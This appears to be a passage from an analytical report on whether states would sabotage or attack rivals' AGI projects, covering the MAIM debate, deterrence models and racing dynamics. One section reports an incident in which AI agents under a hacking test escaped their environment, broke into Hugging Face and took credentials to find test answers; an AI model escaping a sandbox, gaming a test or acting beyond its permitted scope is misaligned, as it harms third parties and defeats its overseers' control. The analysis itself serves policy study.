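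The RAND version also gives more prominence to leaders' beliefs. Both abstracts open with the question of what follows if "technology futurists" are right about AGI, but the main finding Clark quotes from the RAND text is that the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. This is especially so if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. The difference may be more of emphasis than of substance, since theories of preventive war have always been about expected shifts in power. Still, because the odds depend on what leaders expect, measuring AI models cannot by itself show whether an attack is coming.

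Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AGI might be helps them prepare, but it may also give them the belief that makes an attack most likely. In the RAND exercise, those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a response that would have meant bypassing the government's traditional processes, which are among the things that slow a frightened government down.

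Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is less confident of restraint than most contributors to the Perry World House volume. He argues that the Cold War superpowers had a long time to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and set up ways to communicate, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, blames uncertainty more than speed, and thinks quick progress that rivals could observe would be safer than a long period of guesswork. Much of Brundage's argument is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's framework, in which the risk is highest when a fast shift threatens a state's survival. He adds a reason to think such a shift could come before governments had worked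 out how to handle it.

### The objections to MAIM

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) replied directly to Hendrycks and colleagues in the month that *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, and Mazarr later restated its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Rehman and colleagues think MAIM's central threat is not believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker would also have trouble knowing when to act, because no obvious threshold separates a tolerable project from an intolerable one, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. The threat also gives a state a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rival struck,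 it could block the attack. They feared that the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's labs for signs of a breakthrough.

An attacker might need to hit hundreds of targets to destroy a country's AI industry. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop particular projects, which may depend on far fewer sites, and they expect states to try covert methods before missiles. The objection about timing is harder to answer, because hackers also need to know when to act. The claims that the threat is unbelievable and that it is destabilising are also in some tension. Both could be true if neither government could rely on the other to recognise that its own chances were poor. In that case, though, the argument implies that governments will sometimes hold back and sometimes misjudge their chances and attack.

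Mazarr proposes mutual restraint as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also calls for better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience to attack.

He can recommend restraint because he expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields. He also expects many of its benefits to take years to arrive, because scientists have to test discoveries and factories have to make products. If so, there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest.

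Fearon's model shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, the rising state's chance of winning a war jumped from 30 to 80 per cent in a year, and the declining state attacked. Suppose that chance rose by four percentage points a year instead. In the first year, giving way would be worth 6.04 to the declining state and fighting would be worth 6, so it would keep the peace. Giving way would also be the better choice in each later year. After 12 years, the rising state's chance of winning would have reached 78 per cent, and the declining state would be almost as weak as it became in one year in the original example.

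Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as the real path of the technology. He thinks neither Washington nor Beijing yet expects a sudden, decisive threshold. But in September 2026 Stokes called for American agencies to plan for disrupting a Chinese AGI effort, which suggests that this could change, at least in Washington.

### Why nuclear weapons might make second place tolerable

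Even a sudden shift in power might not threaten a state that has nuclear weapons. Fearon makes this argument in the Perry World House volume, thirty years after his paper explaining why declining states attack. He thinks neither an intensive arms race nor a pre-emptive attack is justified, because AGI is too unlikely to produce a decisive weapon or overturn the balance of power.

Fearon's reason is that a nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To take away that power, a state with AGI would need either a nearly perfect defence or a strike that destroyed the other side's submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chances of success. The threatened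 state could also deploy decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to attack, such as smuggling in small nuclear devices along drug routes. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and American pressure has not persuaded it to stop developing them. A speaker in an interview by Luisa Rodriguez makes a similar point about Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's. If an enormous lead in wealth and conventional arms gives the United States so little control over these countries, an enormous lead in AI might not give it much more.

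In terms of Fearon's earlier model, nuclear weapons limit what the rising state can take. The declining state in the example attacked because it would have had to settle for 10 per cent from the next year. If its nuclear weapons guaranteed it 60 per cent, giving way would be worth 6.4 and fighting only 6, so it would wait. If the rival also has nuclear weapons, a war could do far more damage than the war in the example.

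Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply similar reasoning to American policy in *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They say that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. Under the strategy of restraint they favour, a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to undermine the country's security. This is advice about how Washington should see the matter, though, and they acknowledge that the current administration, which states in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power", sees it differently. The argument also does not apply to a lagging state that has no nuclear weapons, and applies only weakly to one whose arsenal is small enough for a rival to find.

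In defense of MAIM, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. The lasting advantage would be the ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else, so the argument does not depend on any one superweapon. Fearon would reply that turning ideas into factories, weapons and trained forces still takes time, which rivals can use to respond. But he grants that if one may assume any capability the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI work at once, by force if necessary. He and MAIM's defenders therefore disagree mainly about what AGI could do, and much less about how a state should respond if it were that capable.

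Fearon's argument also does not cover some dangers. Nuclear weapons protect a state's most vital interests, but AGI might still help a rival seize territory that matters less to the defender. He mentions better targeting early in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also cannot deter an AI that its developers have lost control of. Fearon says he has no considered view of that danger, so he answers only the half of Hendrycks and colleagues' survival argument that concerns a rival's victory.

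### Sabotage below the threshold of war

Most of this reasoning concerns war, and a lagging power has less demanding options. The finding that war is improbable is weak evidence about how often states will tamper with each other's training runs, which Levy would not count as war. In the Perry World House volume, Mueller uses a broader definition of preventive attack that includes cyberattacks, subtle sabotage and assassination. He warns that strong defences discourage an attacker only if it has something to lose by attacking. A state with little to lose has little reason not to try, even when it will almost certainly fail, and some ways of attacking AI need only a very small investment.

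Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying the leader is worth 10 to the lagging state. A missile strike has a 60 per cent chance of causing the delay but brings retaliation that does the attacker 50 units of harm, so on average it loses 44. A covert operation has only a 10 per cent chance of success but takes resources worth just 0.5, so on average it gains 0.5. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the victim traces the operation and retaliates as harshly as it would for missiles, the average gain becomes a loss of 2. If the victim would retaliate only a tenth as harshly, the average is a gain of 0.25. Covert sabotage is therefore worth attempting only if it is hard to trace or the victim is likely to respond mildly.

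The arguments about motive apply to sabotage better than those about the consequences of war. If AGI arrives gradually, or gives little power over nuclear-armed states, a lagging government has less to gain from any kind of interference. But it needs a much weaker motive to approve a hack than to start a war, so showing that a state would survive in second place doesn't show that it would refrain from sabotage. Nuclear weapons may even encourage small attacks, because two states that are each confident of avoiding nuclear war may feel freer to harm each other in lesser ways. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox.

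Burdette and Demelash's comparison between leaders and laggards probably applies only partly here. A monopolist would also be tempted to use covert methods, but its greater strength matters less when the weaker state has the means to use them too.

Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", content to let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to put the technology to better use. China would then prioritize espionage and have a reason to avoid covert sabotage as well as war, since either would slow the research it hoped to exploit. An intruder who damaged a training run might also expose the access that made the spying possible.

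## The case that sabotage would be tempting but unreliable

Unlike a government that is content to follow, one that fears being dominated has a strong reason to damage the leader, but it may doubt that sabotage would save it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make a similar argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). They question whether superintelligence would let one state rule the world, but assume for the sake of argument that it would and ask whether a rival could prevent this. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied to them and several other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025).

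### Delaney's three claims

Delaney has since put rough probabilities on the argument for MAIM, with the United States as the leader and China as the lagging power. He is about 70 per cent confident that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. He believes this mainly because an intelligence explosion is possible and he expects Beijing to watch American AI closely. But he thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so China might be caught unprepared. Chinese spies could also describe an American project accurately without anyone in Beijing understanding what it meant for China.

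If China has this fear, Delaney puts the chance that it acts on it at about 60 per cent. The mildest actions he lists are cyberattacks on training runs and hired criminals cutting a data centre's fibre-optic cables. The list then escalates to assassinations of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the continent. He thinks the likelihood falls steeply as the actions become more severe. China would take large risks to protect its sovereignty, but it would also fear escalation. Its long-range missiles apparently cannot deliver a strike that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear, so even a limited attack on a data centre might look like the start of a nuclear war.

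Delaney also estimates about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. He thinks American voters would care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI as part of a deal. But American politicians might see backing down as weakness. They might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

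Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that this sequence slows AI development by at least six months. He counts China as having acted only if its attacks delay American AI by six months or more, so a failed hack or a two-month delay doesn't count. The chance that China attempts sabotage must therefore be higher than his figures suggest. The figures also imply a 42 per cent chance that China is afraid and does that much damage. This is made up of the 25 per cent chance that the United States then backs down and a 17 per cent chance that it presses on, which is probably the outcome most likely to end in war. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

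Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that governments would understand the stakes in time. So did David Abecassis, whose critique *Refining MAIM* was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little persuading, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are already their job. Their reply is convincing about the preparations but less so about the attack itself, which political leaders would have to order after accepting both the forecast and the risk.

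### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to hit back, and they would almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this.

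They think MAIM clearly fails four of these tests. AI development involves no unmistakable act that calls for a response, a rival may be unable to observe it, attacks that use AI may be hard to trace, and governments do not yet share an understanding of the rules. They mark the other three as uncertain: whether a state could still hit back after an AI-enabled attack, whether sabotage would succeed, and whether developers will keep control of their systems.

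Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. Under MAIM a state acts first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike or proof of who attacked it. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though real conditions never quite matched the theory.

They are right about surviving weapons, but a state that has to act first depends much more on good information about its rival.

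### What a rival would have to detect

Jason Ross Arnold thinks this is the weakest part of MAIM. He explains why in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits. A rival would have to find out which of the leader's labs were close to superintelligence, how fast they were progressing, and whether it could still stop them.

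Some of the evidence is easy to observe. A large data centre is hard to hide during construction, and once running it gives off a lot of heat and uses a lot of power. Labs also release models. Leading Chinese companies increasingly let anyone download theirs, so foreign analysts can test them directly.

Arnold accepts that states should track computing power, chips and data centres, but he thinks Hendrycks and colleagues rely too much on these measures. A better algorithm, a new architecture (the basic design of a model) or a way to learn more from the same data might matter as much, and none of these would be visible from above. Released models are also an imperfect guide to a lab's progress, because the lab can keep a better one for its own use.

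Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and infrastructure than the leading American models required, and credited its success partly to better algorithms. He quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 shows that counting chips can mislead, but it is only a partial precedent, because it brought a follower closer to the leaders and DeepSeek published it. A government that relied on sabotage would have to detect a leader that was pulling away in secret.

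Rapid AI progress would make this harder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a "fast takeoff" in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. No intelligence service could discover that, persuade its government to act and mount an attack in time. Even if progress were slower, the service would have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some of them at several sites, plus others in allied countries, such as Mistral in France.

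He thinks China has the easier task, because American labs have lax security and spies can operate more freely in an open society. Chinese labs have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. If the United States fell behind and considered the measures Stokes lists, it would therefore have worse information for choosing targets than China has now.

Spying on a lab to measure its progress could itself cause trouble, because a spy sent to do that looks the same as one sent to steal the lab's secrets, and may end up doing both. The leader would also have good reason to spread false information that made its AI look less advanced than it was.

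### Two ways to be wrong

These gaps could lead a government to sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages the project they seem to be for, but China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In his example of a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new architecture and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

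Without better intelligence, a government can reduce false alarms only by missing more dangerous projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has 50 large AI projects and one is dangerous. Analysts use a test that catches a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time but raises a false alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless ones. On average they will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 4.9 harmless ones, so a flagged project has only about a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous. A stricter test might raise false alarms over only 1 per cent of the harmless projects but catch the dangerous one only 60 per cent of the time. A flagged project would then have about a 55 per cent chance of being dangerous, but the analysts would miss the dangerous project 40 per cent of the time.

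A government that expected missing a dangerous project to lead to its permanent subjugation would prefer the looser test, and most of its attacks would hit harmless projects. Poor visibility can therefore make sabotage less effective without making it less likely. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, and so feels pressure to attack first.

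Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this, including that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken attacks. But they say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They propose agreed limits and AI-assisted inspections to reduce that danger.

This is a fair defence of those proposals, but it does not make sabotage any more reliable. If the danger exists with or without MAIM, a lagging power that acts alone will sometimes hit the wrong project or miss the right one. Inspections would help, but Arnold points out that the AI tools for them do not exist yet and might arrive too late. The leader would also have to let the inspectors in, so inspections would be of little use to a government planning covert sabotage against an uncooperative rival.

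### No obvious moment to act

Even a government with excellent intelligence would have to decide when to attack. The leader can approach superintelligence in steps each too small to justify an attack, such as a slightly larger training run or a few more research tasks handed to AI, which Wildeford and Delaney call a "salami slicing problem". A rival that lets one step pass will find it hard to explain why it can't tolerate the next.

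In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI set out what a usable red line would need. The threatening state must be able to monitor the activity, both sides must know where the line is, and crossing it must correspond to something the threatening state wants to prevent. Their example is training a model that reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. This line would be difficult to enforce, because outsiders could hardly measure the model's ability before the lab had trained it, and by then it would be too late to sabotage the training run.

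Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line. They propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion, when AIs do AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that if this proved wrong, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line.

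They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney points out that NATO countries have not told Russia exactly which incursions would lead them to shoot down a jet or drone, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

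These examples show that a state can be vague about its response and still deter. But in both, the provocation is easy to see. Everyone would notice a blackout, and radar can pick up a jet. A recursion would take place on computers inside a lab, and Delaney calls it "quite fuzzy and continuous". The share of a lab's research done by AI could rise from 20 to 95 per cent without the recursion beginning on any particular day. Hendrycks and Khoja have answered the claim that MAIM needs a precise line, but a rival may still be unable to tell when the leader has crossed even a vague one. Vagueness might make a cautious leader slow down earlier than it had to, but it would have less effect on a leader that thought nobody could see inside the lab.

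### Whether the threat would be believed

A state that threatens sabotage may be deterred from carrying it out. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they doubted that an attack would work. The United States could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. If it knew that China had these doubts, it would have little reason to slow down.

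Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would work at present. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most labs have weak security. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. The leader could fix these weaknesses only slowly, and doing so would take money and effort away from its research.

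Delaney adds that China might not need to stop a training run. It could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model for military work. A false claim would take China almost no effort, but it would achieve little if American engineers could show that the model had no such flaws.

This is a good answer to the charge that frontier AI is too hard to damage, but it does much less to show that China would accept the possible consequences. On that point, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that attitudes will change. Training a large model now counts as normal business, while firing missiles at a data centre would be an outrage. They reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted that idea after they had seen what nuclear weapons could do, whereas a government deciding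 whether to stop a superintelligence would have to act before anyone had seen one.

Rehman and colleagues also object that giving in may be no better for the leader than being attacked. The leader loses its project whether it halts in response to a threat or carries on and is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop the leader. The leader would have to spend heavily on protection, it might choose less alarming research methods, and if it refused to talk, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions.

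That claim is more modest and more plausible than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that the threat would discourage the attempt. A lagging power that wanted time to catch up could be satisfied with slowing the leader down, but one that expected the leader to lose control of a superintelligence would only delay that loss of control.

### Knowing who did it

Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and that a swarm of AI agents might attack with no clear operator. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a leading country that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could not identify the saboteur.

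This works as long as the leader thinks of sabotage as a hazard, like bad weather, that makes the project a poor investment. But it conflicts with their argument that, if talks have failed to establish a red line, a mild early attack can serve as a warning that the leader has crossed one. The warning works only if the leader knows who attacked and why. A leader that guesses wrong might retaliate against an innocent country or mistake an accident for an attack.

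An incident in July 2026 showed how an accident could look like an attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. The system had taken credentials, moved through several groups of servers and reached internal datasets. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had been used, and it reported the breach to law enforcement.

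On 20 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. The next day OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models had got out of the test environment and onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broken in to get them. No government was behind the attack, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target.

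The security company Trend Micro says that Hugging Face spent five days responding as if it were under attack, which was reasonable because security logs record an intruder's actions but not its intent. Stolen credentials and a search for internal data would also be consistent with a foreign intelligence operation. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after the FBI had been notified. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. If the Reuters account is right, a company can carry out an attack without knowing it, and its government could not then give an informed denial.

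OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and they worked together once OpenAI had come forward. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese lab in the middle of a training run, during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to an American company. The US government would have said, truthfully, that it had not ordered the attack, and the Chinese government would have had to decide, perhaps within days, whether to believe it. The Hugging Face breach makes this situation easy to imagine, though it is not evidence of how often governments would make the wrong decision.

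### Whether the threat could last

If a single act of sabotage is unreliable, a long peace built on the threat of sabotage would be even less reliable. Barnett and Scher call such a peace, which is much like MAIM, "Threat of Sabotage", and consider it as one of four possible futures. They rate its risk of war as high, its risk of losing control of AI as medium, and its risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low. They rate a world like today's, with little government involvement, as medium for war and high for the other two risks. By these ratings, the threat of sabotage would make AI itself less dangerous but war more likely. The ratings are their own judgements, and they give the best ones to the future they favour, an internationally agreed halt.

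They think stability would depend on how well countries can see each other's progress, how well they can sabotage it, and the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to advance secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. In a made-up example, a rival needs three months to discover a secret project and two more to disable it. If the breakout time is eight months, the rival has three months to spare. If automated research makes the project ten times faster, the breakout takes less than a month, and the rival discovers it about two months too late.

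Breakout times could shrink if developers no longer needed long training runs on many thousands of chips, as they do for today's most capable models. Barnett and Scher point out that a dangerous ability might one day need only a small amount of further training on an existing model, which a rival would find much harder to detect or prevent.

Methods of sabotage might also run out. Each attack uses up a method and shows the victim what to repair, so Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of methods that still work could fall towards zero. That would leave only the threat of missiles, which would make the situation dangerously unstable, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

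Countries could lengthen breakout times by giving up some of what makes a quick advance possible. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Countries might also have to delete models capable of doing AI research, though Barnett and Scher think it would be difficult to verify that a rival had done this. The threat of sabotage was attractive partly because it seemed to need no treaty, but these measures would need a very demanding one. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat as the way to reach such a treaty, because states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason. The threat might give them that reason, but they would have to complete the negotiations without a mistaken attack.

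## When falling behind makes sabotage worth its cost

Whether or not a treaty is likely, a government considering sabotage has to weigh the harm it hopes to avoid against the harm the attack might bring on itself. If lagging powers are as dangerous as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, a state should have more reason to attack as it falls further behind. A simple inequality helps show when an attack becomes worthwhile.

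### A simple test

Sabotage is worth its cost to the lagging state if

s × p × L > c + d × R

The left side is the benefit of the attack. The government believes the leader has a chance p of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and the government would lose L if that happened. The attack removes a share s of that chance. On the right side, c is the cost of carrying out the attack, d is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and R is the harm the victim would then do in retaliation.

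As an illustration, let L be 100, s 0.5, c 1, d 0.5 and R 15. The expected cost of the attack is then 1 + 0.5 × 15 = 8.5, whatever the government believes about AI. A government that puts p at 5 per cent expects a benefit of 2.5 and leaves the leader alone, while one that puts p at 40 per cent expects a benefit of 20 and attacks. The expected benefit equals the expected cost when p is 17 per cent.

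The leader's AI could be the same in both cases, because one alarming intelligence report could move a cabinet's estimate from 5 to 40 per cent.

The leader can make the attack unattractive by threatening harsher retaliation or by improving its security.

| Case | Benefit at p = 0.40 | Cost | Attack pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20 | 8.5 | 0.17 |
| Harsher retaliation (R = 50) | 20 | 26 | 0.52 |
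| Better security (s = 0.1) | 4 | 8.5 | 0.85 |

Either change is enough to stop the attack at p = 0.40. But harsher retaliation works only if the victim is reasonably likely to identify the attacker. If d fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected cost with R at 50 would be only 11, and the attack would be worthwhile again. Better security lowers the benefit of an attack even if nobody identifies the attacker, but it may not be enough without some risk of identification. An attacker certain to stay hidden would face a cost of only 1, so even a benefit of 4 would make the attack worthwhile. Neither measure alone is enough against a government that is nearly certain of disaster. At p = 0.90, the benefit is 45 against a leader with harsher retaliation and 9 against one with better security, so the attack is worthwhile in both cases, though not against a leader that has taken both measures.

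The inequality treats R as fixed, but R probably shrinks as a government becomes more desperate. A government that expects to lose everything to the leader anyway has less to lose from retaliation.

### Why a longer lag can weaken the case

The lag affects the inequality only by changing its terms, and some of those changes weaken the case for sabotage.

A longer lag probably raises p, because the leader would have more time alone with a superior system. But it also lowers s for any attack that causes a fixed delay. An attack that delays the leader by three months cuts a four-month gap to one month, but it cuts a twelve-month gap only to nine, which may still be plenty of time for the leader to do whatever the lagging state feared.

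The next table uses made-up values for p and s to show how the two effects might combine, with L still at 100 and the cost of the attack at 8.5.

| Gap | p | s | Benefit | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.05 | 0.80 | 4 | No |
| 4 months | 0.30 | 0.60 | 18 | Yes |
| 12 months | 0.50 | 0.15 | 7.5 | No |
| 24 months | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3 | No |

Different values would move the peak, but a peak will exist if s eventually falls faster than p rises, which seems likely because p cannot go above 1. On these assumptions, a state that is moderately far behind is the most tempted by a modest attack.

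A state twelve months behind could attack four times, but with a 50 per cent chance of being caught each time, it would have only about a 6 per cent chance of getting away with all four. It could instead attempt a more destructive attack, which would delay the leader for longer and invite worse retaliation. So a state far behind has less reason to launch a small attack and more reason to consider a drastic one.

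The calculation also assumes that the lagging state wants to close the gap. If the state only needs three months to hide its missile launchers or finish a negotiation, a three-month delay helps it as much when it is twelve months behind as when it is four months behind.

### Damaging the leader or building more

Economists use a simple model of contests to study rivalries such as lawsuits and arms races. In this model, each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If a lagging state has 20 units of AI capacity and the leader has 80, the lagging state has a 20 per cent chance of winning. Building another 10 units would raise its chance to 30 out of 110, or about 27 per cent. Destroying 10 of the leader's units would raise it to only 20 out of 90, or about 22 per cent, so the gain from building is more than three times the gain from sabotage.

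For the leader, by contrast, building 10 more units raises its chance from 80 to 82 per cent, while destroying 10 of its rival's 20 raises it to 89 per cent. If destroying a unit costs as much as building one, sabotage is a better use of money for the leader than for the lagging state. Burdette and Demelash also think a monopolist is more likely to attack, though for a different reason.

For small changes, the lagging state's gain from destroying a unit of the leader's capacity, divided by its gain from building a unit of its own, equals its capacity divided by the leader's. If the lagging state has 20 units and the leader has 80, destroying a unit is worth a quarter as much as building one, so sabotage is the better choice only if it costs less than a quarter as much per unit. At 10 against 90, it has to cost less than a ninth as much. In this model, falling further behind makes sabotage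 harder to justify as an alternative to building.

But destruction can easily be that cheap. A data centre costs billions of dollars, and a successful intrusion into its cooling system might cost a tiny fraction of that. Sabotage also becomes more attractive if the lagging state cannot build more at any reasonable price, for instance because other countries will not sell it chips. Export controls might therefore increase the incentive for sabotage even if they did not change how far behind the state was.

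When two states lag behind the leader, each has some reason to wait for the other to carry out the sabotage. If the leader has 80 units of capacity and the lagging states have 20 each, each lagging state has a 17 per cent chance of winning. If one of them destroys half the leader's capacity, both chances rise to 25 per cent, but only the saboteur risks retaliation.

The main weakness of this model is its assumption that extra capacity always helps a little. If the stronger side nearly always wins, a small attack is almost worthless to a state that is far behind but could decide the race for one that is close. The value of an attack then peaks at the same gap as in the table of gaps.

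### Copying instead

Even when an attack passes the test, the government may have a better option. With the original numbers and p at 40 per cent, sabotage gives the lagging state a net gain of 11.5. Suppose stealing the leader's model weights would remove only 40 per cent of the danger instead of 50, but would bring retaliation worth 2 instead of 15, because states usually tolerate spying better than damage. If the cost and the chance of discovery are unchanged, theft gives a net gain of 14, so the government would choose it even though sabotage would remove more of the danger.

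This result depends on whether a stolen copy of the model would help in time. A state with too few chips to run it at scale would gain less from it, and a state that mainly feared losing control of AI might gain nothing. Those governments are more likely to be choosing among sabotage, racing and bargaining.

### Racing with fewer precautions

A lagging state can also try to catch up by spending less time on safety. This gives the leader no attack to retaliate against, but it puts every country at risk. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Each might then launch an unfinished system to avoid coming second.

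Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when this pressure is strong enough to make racing inevitable. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still has a chance x of being first, but x is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared cost, h, from a less safe AGI. The countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if

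(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > h

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival holds back. For example, using numbers that are not from the report, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the left side is 12. If h is 10, two cautious countries get 70 each, but a country that accelerates alone gets 72 and leaves its rival with 48. Both therefore accelerate and get 60 each.

If h is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets only 62, so two cautious countries have no reason to change course. Two accelerating countries have no reason to change either, since each gets 50 and one that slowed down alone would get 38, because its rival would still expose it to the danger. Restraint is possible, but each country has to be confident that the other is holding back.

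Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and ordinary AI progress brings in money until it does. In the version where each country sticks to one strategy throughout, restraint lasts if the cautious approach earns enough extra. With h at 10 in the example above, it has to earn only about 0.02 more per round than accelerating alone if each round has a 1 per cent chance of producing AGI, but 2 more if the chance is 50 per cent. A government that comes to believe AGI is close therefore has a stronger reason to cut corners, even if the prize is no bigger.

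The difference between A and B works much like L in the test for sabotage. If second place is nearly as good as first, a country gains little from either racing or sabotage. But the two countries in this model are identical and neither can attack the other, so the model does not test whether falling behind makes a state more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues list assumptions that later work could change, including those about unequal payoffs, differing perceptions and an advantage to coming second.

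Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, because one of their two states, the Frontrunner, is ahead of the other, the Laggard. Each can race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states. The authors ask how bad this loss of control would have to be, relative to the value of winning safely, before each state preferred to pause.

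If winning is everything and neither state has much doubt about what building superintelligence requires, the paper's formula makes a mutual pause worthwhile for two evenly matched states once losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the Frontrunner instead has a lead large enough to give it an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it would keep to a mutual pause even if losing control did it no harm, because racing would add a risk of disaster to a contest it was already likely to win. The Laggard would keep to the pause only if losing control were about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

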